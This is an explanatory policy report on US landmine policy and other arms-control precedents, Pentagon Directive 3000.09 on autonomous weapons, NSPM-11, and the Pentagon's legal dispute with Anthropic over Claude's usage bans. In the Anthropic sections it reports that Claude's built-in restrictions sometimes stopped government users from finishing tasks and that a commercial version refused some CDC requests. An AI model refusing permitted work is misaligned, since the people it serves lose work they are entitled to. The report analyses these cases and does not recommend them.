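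American policy on landmines has been much less steady than American practice. In 2014 President Barack Obama ended production of anti-personnel mines and ruled out their use everywhere except Korea. Donald Trump reversed this in January 2020 (Stimson Center, *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*). President Joe Biden restored most of Obama's limits in June 2022, again excepting Korea (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy*, 2024), but in late 2024 he approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the Ukrainians needed something to slow the Russian advance (Mutalov, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*, 2024).

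Trump's second administration scrapped the Biden policy in December 2025. In a memo to the armed forces, the Department of War (2025), the Pentagon's new name, argued that the United States had given up military advantages by restricting mines. It said mines stop defenders from being outflanked, steer attackers into places where American firepower can reach them, and save troops and ammunition. The memo's interim policy removed all geographic limits and let regional commanders decide when to use mines.

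The memo keeps some limits. It bars "persistent" mines, which stay dangerous indefinitely, and requires every activated mine to destroy itself within 30 days, with a backup feature that disables it if self-destruction fails. It also follows the 1996 restrictions, which bind the United States by treaty. American presidents changed landmine policy five times between 2014 and 2025, but none abandoned that treaty.

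In March 2026, during the war with Iran, mines of an American type turned up in a village near Shiraz. Iranian state television said they had killed several people. US Central Command declined to comment, but CBS News's *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* reported that the United States was the only party to the war known to have the system that drops them. These were anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa treaty allows. The same system can also scatter anti-personnel mines, and Human Rights Watch asked in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) whether it had done so and what American policy now was.

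By then the treaty was losing members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. According to Abramson, no humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many before. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty, but the text does not permit suspension. Under the treaty, Ukraine also cannot withdraw while it is at war.

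The American reversal did not set off these departures. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving in March 2025, nine months before the Pentagon's memo, and the departing governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Biden's earlier shipments to Ukraine may have made leaving less embarrassing, but the threat from Russia was a much more pressing reason. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines widely in Ukraine, so the departures support critics who say that states will not keep to a norm when a dangerous rival ignores it.

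Most members do not border Russia and have stayed in the treaty. It still has 162 parties, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The Landmine Monitor, an annual report by campaigners, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, the most in five years. Many were victims of older wars. In Syria, for example, casualties rose by more than half as civilians returned home after the fall of the Assad government.

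Outsiders can usually detect mine use eventually, because mines stay in the ground and injure people, but they can't always tell who laid the mines. Landmine Monitor found evidence of new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia but could not confirm who was responsible. Stockpiles are harder to check, and monitors depend largely on what governments declare.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

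| Case | Cost of restraint to the United States | Could others observe compliance? | How rivals responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low: it had nuclear weapons | Hardly, without inspections | The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests | Very low: it kept its missiles | Yes, by tracking debris | China and Russia voted against; no known test of this kind since 2021 |
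| Landmines | Higher, especially in Korea | Use, usually; stockpiles, much less | Russia and China stayed out; Russia uses mines widely |

The United States gave up biological weapons and destructive anti-satellite tests because it had little use for them, but it refused to give up the landmines it thought it needed in Korea. Military AI is valuable for almost everything an army does, so these cases suggest that the United States is unlikely to renounce it. Tucker reads Nixon's decision as a message that biological weapons had little military use. A president could not credibly say the same of AI while the Pentagon is buying so much of it.

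Of these weapons, biological weapons are most like AI in how hard they are to monitor. A hospital and a military targeting cell can use the same AI model, much as a vaccine maker and a weapons laboratory can use the same equipment. Software is even harder to monitor. Nixon could destroy American stocks of biological weapons, but a government that deletes a model may have kept a copy, and testing a new model, unlike destroying a satellite, leaves no debris. A ban on a particular AI capability could therefore fail as the Biological Weapons Convention did, with one side complying, the other cheating and neither trusting the other.

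The anti-satellite pledge suggests a way around part of this problem. It restricts missile tests, which radar can detect, but not the missiles themselves. Governments could similarly agree on AI safety measures that outsiders can see, such as publishing test procedures or notifying each other of serious accidents. Such a norm would be easier to check but would leave gaps. The anti-satellite pledge does not cover weapons in orbit, and a government could publish excellent AI test procedures without following them.

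The self-destructing mine may be the most useful precedent for Lewis's purposes. He asks armed forces to make AI weapons safer rather than give them up, and the CCW restrictions of 1996 take the same approach to mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. Engineers can test a sample against those figures. Armies also have their own reasons to meet them, since their soldiers may have to cross the same ground. That may be why the Pentagon kept a self-destruct rule when it dropped many other limits.

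AI has no equivalent figure yet. A mine can fail in only a few ways, but a general-purpose model can fail in ways its developers never thought of, and Khlaaf and Myers West doubt that the usual tests can produce a failure rate for one. Safer design may not satisfy everyone either. The countries that signed in Ottawa could have allowed self-destructing mines but banned them too. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that the self-destruct feature on the mines in Iran itself endangered anyone nearby.

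These norms depended on the United States to different degrees. Britain proposed the biological ban and Canada organised the one on landmines, so other countries can draft a text and bring governments together. But Canada could not have started the anti-satellite norm in the same way, because it had no anti-satellite missiles and would have given up nothing by promising not to test them. The same is likely to be true of rules for the most capable AI systems, where only the United States and China have much to restrain. Many countries followed the American examples of restraint in 1969 and 2022, but there is no good evidence that those examples persuaded Moscow or Beijing to give up anything they wanted to keep.

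## The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 sets out how the armed forces must design, test, approve and use weapons that can choose their own targets. It is the closest thing the United States has to the safety procedure that Lewis thinks the country needs before it can lead on international norms. Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter signed the original in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks approved the latest public version in the same post in January 2023. President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026.

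Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, mostly by adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but imposed no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the revision, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. The directive is a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, so its value depends on how strictly officials apply it.

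### How the directive sorts weapons

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by whether the weapon or its operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still find, track, identify and rank possible targets, and determine when to fire.

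A specific target group has to be a discrete set of objects, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a certain model. An officer who picks out three tanks on a road and fires a guided missile at them is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer instead sends the missile to look for any tank of that model, the weapon is autonomous.

A weapon's classification can depend on its crew's training as well as its design, so the same hardware can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and the directive still calls them semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people cannot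 agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised", which means that a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The supervisor does not have to approve each target. Two of the directive's four exemptions apply only to supervised weapons.

### Human judgment and the human in the loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people believe it does. It describes weapons that attack without anyone approving the target and explains how to get permission to build them. The senior reviewers would have nothing to review if a person had to approve every attack. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The official may have been describing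 how American forces operate in practice.

The directive requires that a weapon's design let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. They can exercise this judgment well before the attack. Officials reviewing a proposed weapon ask whether its design allows for human judgment in planning as well as in use. A commander might satisfy the standard by deciding where a weapon may search, for how long and for what, and then leaving it to find its targets.

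The directive does not define "appropriate". There is a reasonable case for leaving the term open, since a gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs less human attention than a drone over a town. But without a definition, outsiders can hardly ever show that the Pentagon has broken the rule. A foreign government that copied the standard would also have to decide for itself what "appropriate" meant.

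### Testing

Engineers must test every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those that don't need senior approval. They must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and tries to fool it, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Engineers also test for unexpected behaviour, which is a particular worry with machine learning.

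Testing continues after the first operational trials. The Pentagon has to collect data from the weapon, check that software changes have not weakened its critical safety features, and watch for changes in the battlefield that would make earlier test results unreliable. Weapons that use AI must also be quick to reprogram so that engineers can correct bad behaviour.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate, the kind of fixed limit that Khlaaf and Myers West call for and that the 1996 rules set for self-destructing mines. It calls on the armed forces to "minimize" failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It leaves the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

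### The two senior reviews

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, are among the three both times.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official who must approve | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
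| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The weapon, its controls and the crew's training have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Unintended harm | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Safety features and continuing monitoring are in place |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

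Formal development begins after the early design work, so a laboratory can explore an idea without signed approval. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, including a prototype that troops take to war. This closes a loophole, because new drones often reach the battlefield as prototypes.

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
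- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on deployment, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer.

The exemptions for defence cover the warship guns that shoot down incoming missiles. In such cases there is no time to ask permission, and the target is unlikely to be a civilian. The Pentagon's acquisition rules are supposed to require programme managers to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

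In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review requirement. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver applies only to the senior review. The testing rules and the legal review requirement are in other parts of the directive and still apply.

### A loitering munition in the flowchart

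Suppose the Army wants a small drone that circles over a battlefield for up to forty minutes and then dives into an armoured vehicle. In the original design, the operator watches the drone's video and picks the target, so the drone is only semi-autonomous. The first step in the flowchart is to check whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or whether its users will operate it only as a semi-autonomous one. The drone meets the second condition, so the Army can go ahead under its ordinary buying rules.

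Then the enemy starts to jam the video link. The Army proposes new software that recognises tanks and can attack any tank inside a ten-kilometre square after the link fails. This time the answers are different:

1. No earlier approval covers the drone, and "any tank in the square" is not a specific target group. The drone now has an autonomous mode. It does not matter that crews expect to use that mode rarely.
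2. The drone is not a supervised defence of a base or a crewed vehicle. It goes looking for targets, and nobody can supervise it once the link has failed.
3. It is not defending an uncrewed vehicle either.
4. It carries explosives, so it does not qualify as non-lethal.

The Army therefore needs the three signatures before formal development. The reviewers would want to know what the drone does when its forty minutes run out, and whether it can tell an enemy tank from a friendly one or from a large tractor. If they refuse, under the flowchart the Army must not develop or field the weapon. If they approve, the Army builds and tests the drone, then returns for the second review.

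If the officials approve the drone for use against tanks in open desert, and a year later a commander wants to use it against trucks in a city, the Army has to go through both reviews again because the targets and surroundings are substantially different. A major change to the drone's algorithm could also require new reviews. Repeating the reviews is sensible, because the old tests are weak evidence of how the drone would behave among buses and delivery vans. It also means a lot of paperwork for a weapon whose makers may want to change its software every few weeks.

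### How often officials use the review

There is no public count of the weapons that have gone through senior review. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of none that had. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes that finding and adds that a Pentagon official, asked about it at a briefing in January 2023, would not comment on individual weapons. The Pentagon disclosed no more that autumn, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

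The Pentagon has not publicly approved or refused any weapon under the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review is a serious obstacle or a formality. Most weapons may qualify for an exemption, the armed forces may have avoided proposing any that would not, or officials may have approved or rejected some in secret. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, November 2023) reported that a new drone programme might bring such decisions forward.

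Congress should learn more than the public does, because section 1066 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to the defence committees every year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The directive does not require the Pentagon to tell Congress when the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver, so any duty to report one has to come from legislation.

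The directive is a weaker example to other countries because the Pentagon does not publish the results of applying it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence thought the United States should lead partly because its policies were clear and public. Other governments can read the directive and copy its wording, and the Political Declaration of 2023 echoes several of its requirements, but they cannot learn from its results.

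In October 2026, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. However, four officials said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

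Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The guidelines also come from a 2021 memo that, unlike the directive, is not a formal instruction. But the directive depends on much the same work, because it requires monitoring after fielding and consistency with the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy. In February 2026 the division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed that it should address the shortage but had not done so by late October.

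### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and ordered an annual review of the directive. It also replaced NSM-25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) accused the Biden memorandum of burdening the armed forces with "ideological mandates" and leaving them dependent on single suppliers.

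Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) partly supports this description. It instructs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it does not identify any part of Directive 3000.09 as such a barrier. It also orders new safety work, including standard testing methods within 120 days and, if Congress funds it, a test range for military and intelligence AI.

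NSPM-11 requires AI systems to have four qualities, and it defines each of them:

- A *reliable* system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- A *robust* system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended conditions.
- A *steerable* system is one whose internal behaviour people can shape so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
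- A *controllable* system is one that people can monitor and correct.

Robustness is the most demanding of these. The Pentagon's own AI principles ask for testing only within a system's defined uses, and machine-learning systems often fail when conditions differ from their training. But none of the four settles how much a human must decide. The drone in the example could be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable and still choose which tank to hit. NSPM-11 holds commanders accountable and requires systems to respect the chain of command, but it never mentions human judgment over the use of force. If the new directive dropped that standard, it would not obviously conflict with the president's order. (NSPM-11 also seeks to stop suppliers from disabling or altering AI that the armed forces rely on.)

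By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no updated directive had appeared publicly, nor had any report that Hegseth had issued one. He may have missed the deadline or issued a text without publishing it. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

### The case for speed and the fear of friendly fire

Hegseth argued for speed in a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, quoted by NPR. He complained that the Pentagon's committees take months or years to decide anything, and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment." NSPM-11 adds that America's competitors are already deploying autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. On this view, a careful procedure does little good if it leaves American troops facing better weapons than their own.

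The argument is easiest to accept for defence against drones, where a delay can leave soldiers unable to shoot back. In October Hegseth issued guidance to speed up counter-drone weapons, and a spokesperson for the task force in charge said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). In November he issued a revised version, again to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding such weapons (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). But Directive 3000.09 already exempts many of these weapons from senior review, as long as someone supervises them and they fire only at equipment, so most of the delay probably comes from elsewhere.

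The administration has to explain why the existing waiver is not enough for weapons that seek out targets. Its best answer may be that waivers suit a few exceptional weapons, while the Pentagon now wants large numbers of cheap drones and frequent software updates. In a speech on 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed their adoption (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its planners call their work Project Agincourt, after the battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army.

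The Autonomous Warfare Command does not fully exist yet. An internal memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for choosing its commander and scheduled its first operations for 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this kind needs approval from Congress. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

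Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11 that a hurried update with weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire or to the deaths of civilians in countries that host American forces (Gallego 2026). Those countries might then restrict American bases or flights over their territory. An enemy could therefore try to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an accident.

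This makes Lewis's point about allied trust more concrete, since allies could deny the United States the bases from which it fights. A single accident might lead a host government to do so, whatever it thought of American policy in general. Gallego gives no example of an ally restricting access because of an autonomous weapon, and he asks whether the Pentagon has studied the danger. But the 2003 Patriot accident shows that friendly fire is a real risk even when a person approves the shot.

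Gallego asked six questions, including how often the Pentagon briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory and how it would stop decision-support software from recommending friendly troops as targets. The question about software goes beyond Directive 3000.09, which does not cover software that is separate from a weapon. A revision of the directive could therefore satisfy all his concerns about drones without reducing the risk to friendly troops from such software. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June. He had not heard back when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he wrote.

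Horowitz was calmer, telling NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to want weapons that work, but he still thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, said that any policy on AI could be out of date within six months. That is a fair argument for the yearly review, and perhaps against putting too much technical detail in a statute.

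### What Congress might put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons on 10 June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The text draws mainly on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

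The Senate draft would turn the directive's senior review and human judgment standard into law. It does not define "appropriate", but it comes closer than the directive by listing what a weapon must have. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that let them take manual control, and it must keep records of how it chose its targets. The drone in the example probably could not meet these conditions after jamming had cut its link. The draft might therefore rule out some weapons that the directive would allow, depending on how Pentagon lawyers interpreted it.

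The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Analysts could then study the failures of autonomous weapons as CNA studied civilian casualties. Records of near misses are especially valuable because they reveal faults before anyone dies. The United States could also share some of the records with allies as evidence of how its weapons perform, though judging by its habits so far, the Pentagon would probably keep most of them secret.

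The draft would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, so a president could still receive a list of targets from a machine before deciding whether to launch. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning such help in a separate bill.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed text on 5 June. It would instruct the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues, but let it decide the specifics. Leaving the specifics out of the statute matters because a president can order a new directive in a few months, as Trump did, while changing a statute takes a vote in Congress. A statute would therefore be a better sign to foreign governments deciding whether to rely on American rules that those rules will last.

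Both texts would achieve little without people to carry out the tests. The Senate draft gives the central role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and, under the directive, approves the test plans for major programmes. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress refuses the cut, the office will have to test more complicated weapons with far less money, and the senior reviewers will have less evidence when they decide whether to approve a weapon.

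The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Liang had warned in the summer that the Senate's rules might not become law, and *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported on 26 October that Congress was still considering safeguards. Lawmakers could still pass the Senate's rules, settle for the House's shorter instructions, or leave the matter to Hegseth's revision of the directive.

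## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, but the armed forces also use general-purpose AI models, whose developers usually set terms of use. In early 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove such terms from its contracts. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refused to drop two of them, which ban using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The government excluded the company from defence work, and the courts are still deciding whether it had the right to.

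### From a contract term to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic already gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The two bans were in place throughout, and the Pentagon still granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

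That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy on 9 January 2026, when he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The instruction appears in his AI strategy under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Liang reads the instruction as a sign that the Pentagon would also reconsider its own restraints.

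Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept the two bans. On 24 February Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that the government could hardly consider the company both a threat to national security and essential to it.

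Amodei refused in public on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation of the company as a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

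The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

### The case for the Pentagon

Elected leaders, unlike companies, answer to voters for how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The objection grows stronger with the number of suppliers, because a headquarters may run software from dozens of companies and its officers cannot check each one's terms during a battle.

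Michael said he had seen what such a veto might look like. By his account, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Even so, a commander would want such a question settled before the operation began.

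The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war was weaker. Anthropic supplies a finished model that runs on systems the company cannot access, so it cannot change the model, shut it down or see what soldiers ask it. The government eventually stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic had secret access. However, Anthropic trains each new version, and the Pentagon will want new versions, so it could be left with a model that refuses some military tasks because of its training. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

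The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version of Claude before anyone uses it in operations. Judge Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests would miss a hidden fault. Khlaaf and Myers West's doubts about testing general-purpose models might explain it, but those doubts apply equally to other companies' models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

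### The case for Anthropic

Amodei defended the two bans on different grounds. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Models like Claude sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend or repeat errors in their training data, and the danger grows when they act with little supervision. Anthropic has studied Claude's failures more closely than any customer could, so it has good reason to warn that the model is not fit for a job. Makers of other equipment also tell buyers what their products cannot safely do.

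The Pentagon could reply that Directive 3000.09 already requires it to test and review autonomous weapons, and that an "any lawful use" clause does not cancel those duties. But the review results are secret, so a supplier has to trust what the Pentagon says about them.

On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law was out of date. Much of it was written when officials had too few analysts to examine everything they could lawfully obtain. A model could compile a profile of each person from millions of records, and every step might be legal. If so, a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it used to. This concern would remain even if Claude never made a mistake. It is also a political judgment on which an AI company has no special authority, and Congress is the proper body to act on it.

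Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which makes it harder to believe that the company wanted control over military operations. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. If the Pentagon had only ended the contract, Anthropic would have had few grounds to sue.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March.

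| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct in question | Sabotaging or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotaging or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" an information technology product |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The Pentagon won, 2–1, on 25 September |
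| Designation | Set aside | In force |

In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and the administration removed the labels that her order covered, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In August she ruled that the government had broken the law and punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her evidence included a government memo in which Michael said that the risk from Anthropic had increased partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

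The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more deferential and on 8 April refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a war.

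In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and that the Pentagon could not be sure how Claude would behave. He did not accuse the company of bad intentions. He held that under the 2018 law the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", a passage that *Bot Mutiny* quotes. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage, and that Anthropic had been open about its limits.

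The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts also disagree about why the government acted. Judge Lin concluded that it was retaliating against Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The social media posts of 27 February support Judge Lin's conclusion, since Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" before he had completed any formal risk assessment.

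On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat. By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to do so because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

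Meanwhile, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work from Claude to other models by 10 September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### What other suppliers did

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was writing about Anthropic's main rival on the day Anthropic lost its largest military customer, so his message is poor evidence of what OpenAI had accepted.

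Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, so it does not commit their employers. Four technology trade associations also filed a supporting brief, telling Judge Lin that their members had already seen terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared that the government might treat them as it had treated Anthropic. A supplier with that fear may agree to "any lawful use" whatever its engineers think of the risks. Judge Henderson similarly said that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

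### The supplier clauses in NSPM-11

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June turned part of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. Under section 2(c), the agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. No one may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

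Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end their contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies, even where the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each waiver to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

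Breaking Defense interpreted these clauses as aimed at Anthropic, and the waiver as a way for the National Security Agency to keep using Claude Mythos, the company's most advanced model. If so, the government wanted to exclude Anthropic as a danger while still using its best model.

The ban on unapproved changes makes sense for safety as well as control. A new version of a model can behave differently from the one the Pentagon tested, and soldiers should not discover this in the field. But a supplier that finds a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission to fix it.

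The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* divides the dispute into who controls a deployed system and what the system may lawfully do. It finds that section 2(c) of the memorandum answers the question of control. The memorandum is less clear about terms of use. It never mentions "any lawful use", and Anthropic's bans gave the company no technical power to block any use. Officials could still argue that a supplier able to sue over a breach of its terms has the power to "prevent use". They would have a stronger argument against a model that its developer had trained to refuse certain orders.

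### Company terms and public rules

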